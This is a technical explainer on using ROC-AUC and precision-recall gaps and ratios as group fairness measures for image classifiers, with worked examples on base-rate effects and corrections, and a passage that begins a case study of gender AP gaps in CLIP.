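# ROC and precision-recall gaps and ratios between demographic groups as fairness measures for image classifiers

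## ROC and precision-recall areas for each group: terms and formulas

The ROC gap and the precision-recall gap measure how much better a classifier ranks images from one demographic group than images from another. Researchers compute the area under the relevant curve separately for each group, then subtract one area from the other to get the gap or divide them to get a ratio. Most of the work on images is medical. *FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) reports the ROC gap for chest X-rays, and *FOCUS* (2026) includes it in a benchmark of models that read retinal images. Outside medicine, *FairReL* (2026) computes it for a deepfake detector. The gap is attractive in each case because researchers can compute it without first choosing a score threshold for acting on the result.

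### Drawing the two curves

An image classifier might score chest X-rays for one label, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A higher score means a higher predicted likelihood of the label. Testing the classifier requires a set of images with reliable true labels and a record of each patient's group, such as sex or age band. Images that truly have the label are positives, and the rest are negatives. The classifier marks an image as positive if its score is at or above a chosen threshold.

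- The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of images with the label that the classifier calls positive.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the label that the classifier calls positive.
- Precision is the share of truly positive images among those that the classifier calls positive.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a group's images that truly have the label.

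The base rate is a property of the images and has nothing to do with the classifier, although precision depends on it.

The curves are drawn by starting the threshold above every score and lowering it past one image at a time. At the start the classifier labels no image positive, so TPR and FPR are both 0 and precision is undefined (0/0). Each positive image the threshold passes raises TPR by one step, and each negative image raises FPR by one step. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR and runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

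The precision-recall (PR) curve plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Lowering the threshold adds images to the set the classifier calls positive. Adding a positive image moves the curve right and raises precision, or leaves it at 1 if there have been no mistakes yet. Adding a negative image leaves recall unchanged and lowers precision. Sameni (2025) points out in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that the right-hand end of the curve is always at the base rate, because the classifier is then calling every image positive.

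Four images are enough to show both curves. The scores below come from the documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn.

| Threshold | Image that joins | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | positive | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | negative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | positive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

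### The two areas for one group

The area under the ROC curve, or ROC-AUC, has a meaning that does not need the curve at all. Restrict the test set to one group, a. Draw one positive and one negative of that group at random, and write s⁺ and s⁻ for their scores. Then

ROC-AUC(a) = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻).

The ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. Counting ties as half amounts to breaking them at random, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) explains. The table has two positives and two negatives, which make four positive-negative pairs. The classifier orders three pairs correctly and one incorrectly (the positive scores 0.35 and the negative 0.40), so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

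For the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC, most studies compute average precision (AP):

AP(a) = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ.

Here n numbers the thresholds from highest to lowest, Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the nth threshold, and R₀ is 0. Only thresholds where recall rises contribute to AP. If no scores are tied, AP is therefore the average, over all positive images, of the precision at the threshold where each is first classified as positive. For the four images, AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83.

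AP is one of several ways to compute the area under the PR curve. Some software instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines and takes the area beneath, which according to scikit-learn "can be too optimistic". On the four images, however, the straight-line method gives 0.79, which is less than AP. Because the methods can give different values, a study should use the same one for every group, and a reader should check which one each study used before comparing PR gaps across studies.

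A classifier that ranks images at random has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5 in any group. Its expected PR-AUC is usually given as the base rate. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give the example of one positive for every ten negatives, where the random level is 0.09. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, checked the rule by simulation. It scored 10,000 items at random a thousand times, and the mean AP matched the base rate to two decimals.

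The rule is only approximate in small groups, though. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derived the exact expectation. For a complete ranking of N images with m positives it comes to

(m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m) H / (N(N − 1)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

Random ranking gives an expected AP of 0.101 with 10,000 images and 1,000 positives, but 0.138 with 100 images and 10 positives, although the base rate is 10% in both. A classifier that ranked images at random would therefore show an expected AP difference of almost 0.04 between groups of these sizes. For the four images in the table, the random level is 0.68, so the AP of 0.83 is only 0.15 above chance.

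### Gaps and ratios

With two groups, the ROC gap is the higher ROC-AUC minus the lower, and the ROC ratio is the lower divided by the higher. The PR gap and PR ratio are calculated the same way from PR-AUC. A gap of 0 or a ratio of 1 means the two groups have equal areas. Suppose the table describes group a, and that in group b the two positives score 0.9 and 0.7 and the two negatives score 0.3 and 0.2. Both positives in group b score higher than both negatives, so both its areas are 1. The ROC gap is 0.25 and the ROC ratio is 0.75, while the PR gap is 0.17 and the PR ratio is 0.83.

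With more than two groups, researchers usually compare the highest area with the lowest. *FairReL* does this over six combinations of gender and race, and Gao and colleagues similarly define the ROC gap as the largest difference between any two subgroups. The groups in between don't affect the result, so *FairReL* also reports the plain average over the six groups, which gives each group equal weight regardless of size. *FairTune* (2023), a study of medical images, reports the worst-group AUC (the lowest ROC-AUC of any group) alongside the gap. This is sensible because a gap can also shrink when the classifier gets worse for the best-served group without improving for any other.

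ROC-AUC is undefined for a group with no positives or no negatives, because there are no positive-negative pairs to compare, and *FOCUS* reports the ROC gap only where both groups have a defined ROC-AUC. In a very small group, ROC-AUC can take only a few values. Gao and colleagues found only four Native American patients' images in their test set. If one of four images is positive and there are no ties, the ROC-AUC can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Because the gap is calculated from the highest and lowest group values, one such group can determine it. Gao and colleagues therefore merged race into two categories, White and non-White, and they acknowledge that this can conceal unfairness within the merged group.

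Interpreting the size of a gap also requires the two groups' areas. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, note that a difference of 0.10 may have very different clinical implications between 0.90 and 0.80 than between 0.70 and 0.60. Random ranking gives an ROC area of 0.5. The weaker group's margin above that level is three quarters of the stronger group's in the first case and half in the second. The ratios of the areas, 0.89 and 0.86, differ much less.

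There is no agreed ratio below which a classifier is unfair. The four-fifths rule, under which a ratio above 0.8 passes, concerns selection rates in US federal employment regulation. *Common fairness metrics*, in the documentation of the fairness toolkit Fairlearn, calls its use elsewhere invalid. Applied to ratios of ROC areas, the rule would pass a classifier with an area of 0.90 for one group and 0.73 for another.

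### When the sign matters

The highest group's area minus the lowest is never negative, so this gap does not show which group is worse off. Two versions of a classifier can both have a gap of 0.05, with women disadvantaged in one and men in the other. Measuring whether a change helped a particular group requires fixing the order of subtraction in advance. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) always subtracts the area of the lower-prevalence group from that of the higher-prevalence group, because its hypothesis is about which of the two benefits. A signed difference is also better for averaging over repeated training runs, because random variation tends to cancel, whereas unsigned gaps average above zero even when the groups do equally well.

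A ratio can also show which group has the higher area if the same group is always the denominator. Matos and colleagues cite an evaluation by Byrd and colleagues of a score that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. The evaluation divides each group's ROC-AUC by that of a reference group, so ratios can exceed 1, and most groups' ratios did. Patients of unknown ethnicity had a ratio of 0.93. With several groups, the simplest way to show which ones have higher areas is to report every group's area.

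### Classifiers with many labels

Many image classifiers score each image for a dozen labels or more. The standard one-against-the-rest approach evaluates one label at a time, using only that label's scores and treating images that have the label as positive and all others as negative. This yields a separate ROC-AUC and AP for each label and group. It works for labels that exclude each other, such as types of skin lesion, and for labels that can occur together, such as findings on a chest X-ray.

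To summarize areas over several labels, scikit-learn by default takes their unweighted mean, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The gap between groups also depends on whether the areas are averaged before or after subtraction. Suppose a classifier has areas of 0.9 for men and 0.8 for women on one label, and the reverse on another. The absolute gap is 0.1 on each label, so the mean gap is also 0.1. But men and women both average 0.85, so averaging first gives a gap of 0 and hides the differences that a fairness audit is meant to find.

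### Why people avoid a threshold

The older and more common group measures compare decisions, so they require a threshold. Demographic parity requires the classifier to call the same share of images positive in every group, whatever the true labels. Equalized odds requires the same TPR and the same FPR in every group. Equal opportunity, its relaxed form, requires only the same TPR. Fairlearn and *FOCUS* both reduce equalized odds to one number by taking the larger of the TPR difference and the FPR difference.

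Developers often compare models before anyone has set a threshold or decided what a positive result will lead to, and Saito and Rehmsmeier remark that the right value is "not obvious". Once the model is in use, there may be several thresholds. One hospital may use the scores to read urgent scans first and another to decide on a follow-up test, and each will choose its own threshold, or none if it only needs a ranking. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, make the same argument about models that score online comments, and warn that the choice of threshold can drastically change the results of a bias test.

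In a calibrated classifier, 30% of the images with a score of 0.3 have the label, so a threshold of 0.3 has a clear interpretation. Many scores are uncalibrated. They may be raw outputs on an arbitrary scale or similarities between an image and a phrase, and a threshold of 0.5 is then no more natural than any other.

Gao and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold can change the equalized-odds gap. They trained one classifier for four chest X-ray findings and varied only the rule for setting its thresholds. A rule that brings TPR and the true negative rate (1 minus FPR) as close together as possible within each group gave an average equalized-odds gap of 0.129. Two other standard rules gave 0.155 and 0.176. The default threshold of 0.5 gave 0.377, nearly three times the lowest figure. The average ROC gap was 0.076 throughout because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

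*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) chose the ROC gap as its main fairness measure partly because disease prevalence may differ between groups. It used demographic parity only as a supplement because true differences in prevalence affect that measure. This is a fair reason to prefer the ROC gap to demographic parity, but it does not apply to the PR gap.

### What the areas leave out

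A group's ROC-AUC and AP depend only on the order of the scores within that group. Any order-preserving rescaling of all the group's scores, such as halving them, adding 10, or squaring them if they are positive, leaves both areas unchanged, because the images still pass the threshold in the same order as it falls. This holds even if only one group's scores are rescaled.

If group b's scores in the earlier example are halved, its positives score 0.45 and 0.35, still above its negatives at 0.15 and 0.10. Both of its areas therefore remain 1, and the ROC gap still favours b by 0.25. At a shared threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier now finds neither of b's positives, where before it found both. It still finds one of a's two.

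So the areas do not depend on the level of the scores. They do not show whether scores are calibrated or whether one group's scores are higher overall than another's (a score shift), so they cannot show the errors each group would suffer at a shared threshold. They also leave out comparisons across groups, such as whether a sick patient in group b scores higher than a healthy one in group a. Sameni points out more generally that two classifiers can have identical ROC and PR curves but different accuracies. Whether the missing information matters depends on how the classifier is used. A score shift is easy to correct if each group gets its own threshold, but it matters if everyone faces the same threshold or waits in the same queue.

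### Where the area measures sit among the others

Matos and colleagues reviewed fairness metrics for clinical prediction models, whether or not the models use images. They screened 820 records, kept 42 studies and extracted 63 metrics. They sorted the metrics by whether they use the true labels and whether they use scores or thresholded decisions.

| | Uses scores | Uses decisions at a threshold |
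|---|---|---|
| Ignores true labels | 8 metrics | 7, including demographic parity |
| Uses true labels | 22, including comparisons of ROC-AUC and PR-AUC | 26, including equalized odds |

Of the 22 metrics in the same cell as the area measures, 12 concern how well the scores separate positives from negatives, 5 concern calibration, and 5 combine the two. The cell is in the lower row, where metrics are calculated as if the labels were correct. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the missed cases count as negatives, and a classifier that repeats the doctors' mistakes can show no gap. When the labels may encode such inequities, Matos and colleagues consider metrics from the upper row more appropriate.

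They also recommend comparing ROC-AUC between groups, provided a calibration measure accompanies it, which makes up for part of the loss described above. They advise caution with demographic parity and advise against equalized odds, because they think merging TPR and FPR into one figure obscures its meaning. They list the ROC ratio separately and call it inadvisable for now because it lacks clear motivation and clinical validation, yet their own example of a ROC-AUC comparison is the ratio from Byrd and colleagues. A ratio uses the same two areas as a gap, so it is difficult to see why one should need more validation than the other.

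Matos and colleagues based these verdicts on qualitative appraisal and call for simulations and real data to test them. Their most severe verdict relevant here is that comparing PR-AUC between groups is inadvisable, partly because PR-AUC mixes the separation of positives and negatives with clinical usefulness, and partly because it tends to favour groups with a higher base rate.

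## A worked example: equal error rates, base rates of 50% and 10%

PR-AUC can be much higher for the group with the higher base rate, even when a classifier has the same error rates in both groups. For example, suppose a classifier gives every image one of three scores: top, middle or bottom. The test set has 100 images from group A and 500 from group B. Each group has 50 positives, so the base rate is 50% in A and 10% in B.

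| Score | A: positives | A: negatives | B: positives | B: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30 | 5 | 30 | 45 |
| Middle | 15 | 15 | 15 | 135 |
| Bottom | 5 | 30 | 5 | 270 |

B has nine times as many negatives as A at every score, but in both groups 10% of the negatives have the top score, 30% the middle score and 60% the bottom score. A threshold at the top score therefore gives both groups a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1, and a threshold at the middle score gives both a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4.

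Groups A and B have equal TPRs and FPRs at the same threshold, which is a stronger condition than equal ROC areas. In a chest X-ray example from Sutariya and Petersen (2025), a classifier's ROC-AUC for the label "no finding" did not differ significantly between racial groups, but white and Black patients had different TPRs and FPRs at the same threshold.

To get the ROC-AUC, compare the positives at each score with all the negatives in their group:

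- A positive with the top score (60% of positives) beats 90% of negatives and ties with 10%, which counts as 0.95.
- A positive with the middle score (30%) beats 60% and ties with 30%, which counts as 0.75.
- A positive with the bottom score (10%) beats none and ties with 60%, which counts as 0.30.

The ROC-AUC is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.825. The calculation uses only proportions within the positives and within the negatives, so the result is the same for both groups. The ROC gap is 0 and the ROC ratio is 1.

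Average precision multiplies the recall gained at each threshold by the precision there.

| Threshold | Recall gained | Precision in A | Adds to A's AP | Precision in B | Adds to B's AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.6 | 30/35 = 0.857 | 0.514 | 30/75 = 0.400 | 0.240 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 45/65 = 0.692 | 0.208 | 45/225 = 0.200 | 0.060 |
| Bottom | 0.1 | 50/100 = 0.500 | 0.050 | 50/500 = 0.100 | 0.010 |
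| Total | 1.0 | | **0.772** | | **0.310** |

The PR gap is 0.46 and the PR ratio is 0.40. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the classifier works far worse for group B.

### Why precision differs when the error rates do not

Write b for a group's base rate. Of N images, bN are positive, and the classifier finds b × TPR × N of them. The other (1 − b)N are negative, and it wrongly calls (1 − b) × FPR × N of those positive. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of the two:

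precision = b TPR / (b TPR + (1 − b) FPR).

The effect of b is easier to see in odds, meaning true positives per false positive:

precision / (1 − precision) = b/(1 − b) × TPR/FPR.

At the top threshold, TPR/FPR is 6 in both groups. Multiplying it by b/(1 − b), which is 1 in A and 1/9 in B, gives six true positives for every false positive in A and two for every three in B. The ratio of true to false positives is nine times as high in A as in B at every threshold.

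The base rate therefore moves the entire curve. Sameni shows that it affects even the left-hand end, by changing the mix of positives and negatives among the highest scores. Here the curve starts at a precision of 0.86 for A and 0.40 for B. The relevant base rate is the one in the test images. According to *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020), a different ratio of positives to negatives in the training data shifts the threshold but does not change either test curve.

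Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is a fault. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, consider it undesirable when comparing groups. In most image datasets, the share of images with a given label results from how someone put the dataset together, so the AP difference partly reflects which labels go with which groups. They would compare AP only after resampling the test images so that every group has the same ratio of positives to negatives. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do not think dependence on the base rate is intrinsically bad, because a rare label really is harder to find without false alarms.

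Both positions seem right for different datasets. If group B's base rate is 10% in the clinic, doctors who follow up every top score will examine 75 people in B to find 30 cases, but only 35 people in A to find the same number. The ROC gap does not show this extra work. The top score also means an 86% chance of disease in A and 40% in B, so no single probability assigned to that score could be calibrated for both groups. The PR gap combines the effect of the different base rates with any difference in how well the classifier ranks images in each group, and does not show how much is due to each. If the 10% only reflects how someone collected the images, doctors would not face the extra work in the clinic.

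### Dividing by the base rate, or subtracting it

Random ranking has an expected AP close to the base rate, but dividing AP by the base rate does not put the two groups on the same scale. A perfect ranking has an AP of 1 whatever the base rate, so the highest possible quotient is 2 in A and 10 in B. The quotients here are 1.54 for A and 3.10 for B, so B now appears to be the better-served group, but this reversal is an artefact of the difference in scale.

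A better correction is (AP − b)/(1 − b), which gives 0 for an AP equal to the base rate and 1 for a perfect ranking in both groups. Group A again scores higher than B, at 0.54 against 0.23, a gap of 0.31. The formula removes the effect of the base rate only at those two points, so the base rate still affects the score of any useful but imperfect classifier.

### The unreachable part of precision-recall space

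Another possible explanation for the gap is that some combinations of precision and recall cannot occur, a restriction that ROC curves don't have. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a dataset with 100 positives and 200 negatives. A recall of 0.6 with a precision of 0.2 would need 60 true positives and 240 false positives, but the dataset has only 200 negatives.

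The lowest possible precision at recall r follows from the precision formula with FPR set to 1:

precision ≥ b r / (1 − b + b r).

Even a classifier that ranks every negative above every positive gets the area under this floor, which is

1 + (1 − b) ln(1 − b) / b.

The lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve is 0.31 for group A and 0.05 for group B, so A starts about 0.26 higher regardless of the classifier. Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting this minimum from the area and dividing by 1 minus the minimum, so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. They prefer this to (AP − b)/(1 − b), whose lowest possible value depends on the base rate b and is about −0.39 in A and −0.05 in B.

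The correction by Boyd and colleagues gives 0.67 for A and 0.27 for B, a gap of 0.40. This removes only 0.06 of the original gap of 0.46, less than the cruder correction did. Boyd and colleagues expect their measure only to reduce the effect of the base rate. An imperfect classifier's precision depends on the base rate even well above the floor.

The floor matters more when researchers count only the high-recall part of the curve, a natural choice for screening, where missed cases are harmful. Over recalls from 0.8 to 1, the floor takes up 47% of the maximum area in A and 9% in B. The floor also affects averages over labels, because a plain mean combines areas on different scales. Boyd and colleagues describe a film dataset in which the gender label has a base rate near 50% and an area between 0.31 and 1, whereas the genre label, with a base rate near 5%, can have an area of almost 0.

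### Precision at one reference base rate

The formula for precision suggests a more direct repair: keep each group's own TPR and FPR, but put the same base rate into the formula for every group. Siblini and colleagues do this by changing the weight of each false positive. If b₀ is the reference base rate, the corrected precision is

TP / (TP + w FP), where w = b(1 − b₀) / (b₀(1 − b)),

and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. They call the result "calibrated" precision, although it has nothing to do with whether scores match observed frequencies.

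With a reference base rate of 50%, w is 1 in group A and 1/9 in group B. B's 45 false positives at the top threshold then count as 5, so its precision becomes 30/35, the same as A's. The precisions also match at the other thresholds, so both groups have an AP of 0.772. The PR gap is 0 at any other reference too. With a reference of 10%, both APs are 0.310. For comparing patients of different ages, Siblini and colleagues suggest using the average base rate over the groups. Here that is 30%, which gives both groups an AP of 0.609.

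Siblini and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data, drawing scores for positives and negatives from two normal distributions that overlap so heavily that the best possible classifier has a ROC-AUC of only about 0.56. As they lowered the base rate from 50% to 0.1%, the ordinary PR-AUC fell sharply, while the corrected PR-AUC barely changed. When they also made the task harder, the corrected PR-AUC declined smoothly, while the ordinary one fluctuated with the base rate. On real card-fraud data with 0.17% positives, the correction formula closely matched the average result of randomly discarding test cases a thousand times. The formula is preferable because it uses every case and adds no sampling noise.

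The choice of reference doesn't matter when the groups have the same ROC curve, but it can matter when their curves cross. For example, a group C might have TPRs of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 and FPRs of 0.02, 0.4 and 1 at the three thresholds. Its negatives rarely get the top score, but more of its positives get the lowest score.

| Reference base rate | AP for A and B | AP for C | Group ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
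| 50% | 0.772 | 0.722 | A and B |
| 10% | 0.310 | 0.355 | C |

A low reference base rate gives more weight to false positives, which favours C. An auditor could try several reference rates and pick whichever gives the result they want. Siblini and colleagues advise choosing a rate that suits the intended use, and keeping it near the actual base rate if the measure should behave like ordinary PR-AUC. On four datasets with under 1% positives, PR-AUC recomputed at a 50% base rate ranked models more like ROC-AUC than like the original PR-AUC.

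### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to PR-AUC on other grounds. It takes an ordinary average of precision values, whereas the F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's decisions at one threshold, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their alternative converts precision p and recall r into gains:

precision gain = (p − b) / ((1 − b) p)

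recall gain = (r − b) / ((1 − b) r).

A gain is 0 when precision or recall equals the base rate, and 1 when it is perfect. Plotting precision gain against recall gain gives a curve whose area is related to the expected F1 score. Points on this curve can be joined by straight lines, unlike points on an ordinary PR curve. Flach and Kull wanted a better way to choose between models, so comparing groups is a further use.

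For that use the method is half successful. Substituting the precision formula into the precision gain leaves

precision gain = 1 − FPR/TPR,

with no base rate in it. At the three thresholds it is 0.83, 0.56 and 0 in both groups. The recall gain does still contain the base rate. It is 0.33, 0.89 and 1 in A, but 0.93, 0.99 and 1 in B. The points of the two curves have the same heights, and B's are squeezed against the right-hand edge.

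Siblini and colleagues observe that their correction leaves the precision gain unchanged, but that the area under the gain curve still depends on the base rate. They consider the area hardly usable for very rare labels because the gains cluster near 1. At a base rate of 0.3%, for example, a recall of 0.6 has a recall gain of 0.998.

Sutariya and Petersen found a further problem while writing their own implementation. The area starts where the recall gain is 0, which is where recall equals the base rate. If no threshold gives exactly that recall, the software has to interpolate between a point below it and a point above it. The example has no usable lower point, because precision is undefined until the classifier calls something positive, and the first recall available after that is 0.6, which is higher than both base rates. The area is therefore ill-defined for both A and B.

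Three score levels are unusually coarse, but finer scores do not always help. Suppose a group has N images and m positives, with no tied scores, and the highest-scoring image is a positive. The first recall is then 1/m, and it exceeds the base rate m/N whenever m² is less than N. A group of 1,000 images with 30 positives has this problem. (If the highest-scoring image is a negative, there is a usable point at a recall of 0.)

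Sutariya and Petersen's remedy is to start the area at a higher recall gain. The earliest start that works for both groups in the example is 0.926, where B's curve begins. The precision gain from there to the right-hand edge averages 0.19 for A and 0.63 for B, so a measure meant to reduce the influence of the base rate gives a much higher score to the group with fewer positives. Using one reference base rate in the recall gain would make the two curves identical, but at a reference of 50% the first recall of 0.6 would still be too high to compute the full area.

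### Differences and ratios

These corrections leave open whether to compare the groups' areas by difference or by ratio. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) recommends ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. In its main example, predicting reoffending, the FPR is 0.02 for Black defendants and 0.01 for white defendants. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but Black defendants who would not reoffend are twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Yeh and colleagues also asked five teams why they had used differences in earlier fairness papers, and all five had simply followed previous work.

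If two values between 0 and 1 differ by d, the ratio of the smaller to the larger falls short of 1 by d divided by the larger value. This shortfall is at least d because the larger value is at most 1. A ratio close to 1 therefore guarantees a small difference, but the ratio can be far from 1 even when the difference is small.

How much this matters depends on how close the values are to 0. Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million random logistic regression models for each of several settings, using one dataset on reoffending and another on false political statements. The models' false positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference could occur with very different ratios. For accuracy, which stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, the difference almost determined the ratio. They also proved that if both values lie between l and u and differ by d, the ratio falls short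 of 1 by at least d/u and at most d/(l + d).

The choice between gap and ratio matters more for PR-AUCs of rare labels than for ROC-AUCs. If two groups' ROC-AUCs lie between 0.7 and 1, a gap of 0.05 means a ratio between 0.93 and 0.95, so the ratio adds little. PR-AUCs for rare labels can be much lower. If they lie between 0.05 and 1, the same gap allows any ratio from 0.50 to 0.95.

Another weakness of ROC ratios is that they measure ROC-AUC from 0, although chance performance is 0.5. For two pairs of groups, the table gives the ratios of their ROC-AUCs, of their margins above 0.5, and of the shares of positive-negative pairs that the classifier misranks (1 minus the ROC-AUC). Each ratio divides the smaller number by the larger.

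| ROC-AUCs | Gap | Ratio of areas | Ratio of margins above 0.5 | Ratio of misranked shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the classifier is no better than chance for one group, yet it would pass a four-fifths rule. In the second row, the ratio of areas is close to 1, but the classifier misranks twice the share of pairs in the weaker group, 10% against 5%. This is again Yeh and colleagues' argument for using the ratio of errors, which are close to 0, instead of the ratio of successes, which are close to 1. The gap has the modest advantage of being the same size for errors and successes.

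Under random ranking, the PR-AUC ratio is roughly the ratio of the groups' base rates, so it has no fixed chance value. For groups A and B it is about 0.20. (For untied scores, the exact formula of Manzhos and colleagues gives expected APs of 0.52 and 0.11, a ratio of 0.21.) The actual classifier's ratio of 0.40 fails a four-fifths rule even though its error rates are equal for both groups.

The PR gap can grow as a classifier improves. Random scores give each group an AP equal to its base rate, so the gap is 0.40. The classifier in the example raises the gap to 0.46, even though it improves on random scores equally for both groups as measured by TPR and FPR. A perfect classifier reduces the gap to 0. The PR ratio moves in the expected direction here, rising from 0.20 to 0.40 to 1.

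### Balancing positives and negatives leaves ROC-AUC unchanged

Correcting ROC-AUC for the base rate, as some researchers also do, does not change it. Suppose every positive in a group gets a weight v and every negative a weight w. ROC-AUC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative, so each pair gets the weight vw, which cancels when the total for correctly ordered pairs is divided by the total for all pairs. Giving B's negatives a weight of 1/9 makes the group as balanced as A, but its ROC-AUC is still 0.825. Randomly discarding eight ninths of the negatives would change it only by chance. Groups with different base rates can still have different ROC-AUCs if their positives or negatives also differ in how hard they are to recognize, which a later section covers, but balancing does not correct for that.

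*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) describes both ROC-AUC and PR-AUC as sensitive to the ratio of negatives to positives. Its tool searches a dataset for subgroups in which a classifier does unusually badly, and it can multiply each subgroup's result by a factor for class balance. In its simplest form, this factor is the size of the smaller class divided by that of the larger, which is 1 for group A and 0.11 for group B. Class balance distorts PR-AUC but not ROC-AUC, so applying the factor to ROC-AUC could rank a badly served group lower merely because the disease is rare in it.

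Their significance test is a better idea because it compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets that have the same numbers of positives and negatives. Random sets of 50 positives and 450 negatives from the 600 images here would have an AP of around 0.31, so group B's AP would not be unusual.

*BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12 tumour-detection models on 85,355 CT scans, contains the same misunderstanding. An appendix states that the majority class can disproportionately influence standard AUC. It describes a "balanced AUC" meant to avoid this by resampling or reweighting positives and negatives until they contribute equally. By the argument above, a measure defined this way is the ordinary ROC-AUC.

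The published AUCs appear to be areas under ROC "curves" with a single point, joined to the two corners by straight lines. Such an area equals the average of sensitivity and specificity (1 minus FPR). In the results for four racial groups in Merlin, one of the benchmark's six collections of scans, every AUC matches this average, up to rounding. For Asian patients, for example, the model MedNeXt has a sensitivity of 60.0%, a specificity of 95.2% and an AUC of 77.6%. There would be only one point because Chen and colleagues count a scan as positive if the model marks more than a fixed number of voxels (the small cubes that make up a CT scan) as tumour.

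These AUCs therefore depend on a threshold, and differences between them are not ROC gaps in the sense used here. In the three-level example, the one-point area would be 0.75 at either the top or the middle threshold, while the full ROC-AUC is 0.825. For Black patients in Merlin, MedNeXt has a sensitivity of 0%, a specificity of 91.2% and an AUC of 45.6%. This AUC shows only that the model missed every tumour at this one cutoff, not that it ranks scans worse than chance. There were very few tumours to miss, since all 12 models have a sensitivity of either 0% or 50% for this group, which is what two positive scans would produce.

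## Gender gaps in CLIP's object labels: the effect of sampling test images

Giving every group the same base rate before comparing average precision (AP) can change which group a classifier appears to serve better. Hall and colleagues showed this in February 2023 by measuring gaps between images of men and women for one model, and between continents for two others. They varied how they chose, grouped and labelled the test images but did not change the models, so any change in a gap came from the measurement. The finding also applies to newer models, which recognize objects far better than these models from 2020 and 2021, because the AP of any imperfect classifier depends on the base rate.

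### Reading gender from captions and object labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores a label by the similarity between an image and a phrase that names the label. This lets it score labels without specific training on them, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Hall and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version and averaged its predictions over 80 phrasings of each label, such as "a photo of my" followed by the object's name.

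Hall and colleagues tested CLIP on two collections of everyday photographs. Visual Genome has 108,000 images in which people drew boxes around objects and named them. MS-COCO has 123,000 images, with 80 types of object marked and five captions per image. Neither dataset includes gender labels, so the researchers inferred gender from the annotators' words. They put an image in the "man" group if a box had a label such as "groom" or "husband", or if a caption contained a word such as "he". They used words such as "bride", "wife" and "her" for the "woman" group, and dropped images with words from both lists. This method works only for attributes that annotators routinely mention, which excludes skin tone and ethnicity.

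Building groups this way can itself create differences in base rates. Hall and colleagues point out that annotators may write "doctor" for a man and "female doctor" for a woman. The man's image is then left out of both groups, so "doctor" becomes rarer among images of men only because of how annotators write.

The baseline evaluation follows a protocol that Hall, Gustafson and colleagues had used a month earlier in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023). For each label, it subtracts the AP for images of women from the AP for images of men, using all the available images. Excluding labels with fewer than 50 images in either group left 364 labels in Visual Genome and 72 in COCO.

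The earlier paper found 20 objects for which CLIP's AP gap exceeded 5 percentage points in the same direction in both datasets. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues took this as evidence that the gaps are not specific to one dataset. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, if dresses appear more often with women in both datasets, AP will tend to be higher for women in both, even if CLIP ranks images of men and women equally well.

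*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) found that 86.6% of the object types in COCO appeared more often with men than with women, while exceptions included knives, forks and spoons. These counts do not translate directly into base rates, because the groups differ in size. The earlier Visual Genome test had about twice as many images of men as of women, so an object that appeared in the same number of images of each would have about twice the base rate among images of women.

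### From the baseline to a fixed ratio

Hall and colleagues first made the group assignments stricter, in three steps:

- They required boxes with gendered labels to have at least 600 pixels, because a very small figure gives annotators little evidence of gender.
- They replaced this limit with a relative one, since images differ in size. At least one gendered box had to fill 5% of the image, and boxes under 2% no longer counted towards the group.
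- They removed parent-and-child words that annotators often apply to animals. Visual Genome has many pairs of animals labelled "mother" and "child".

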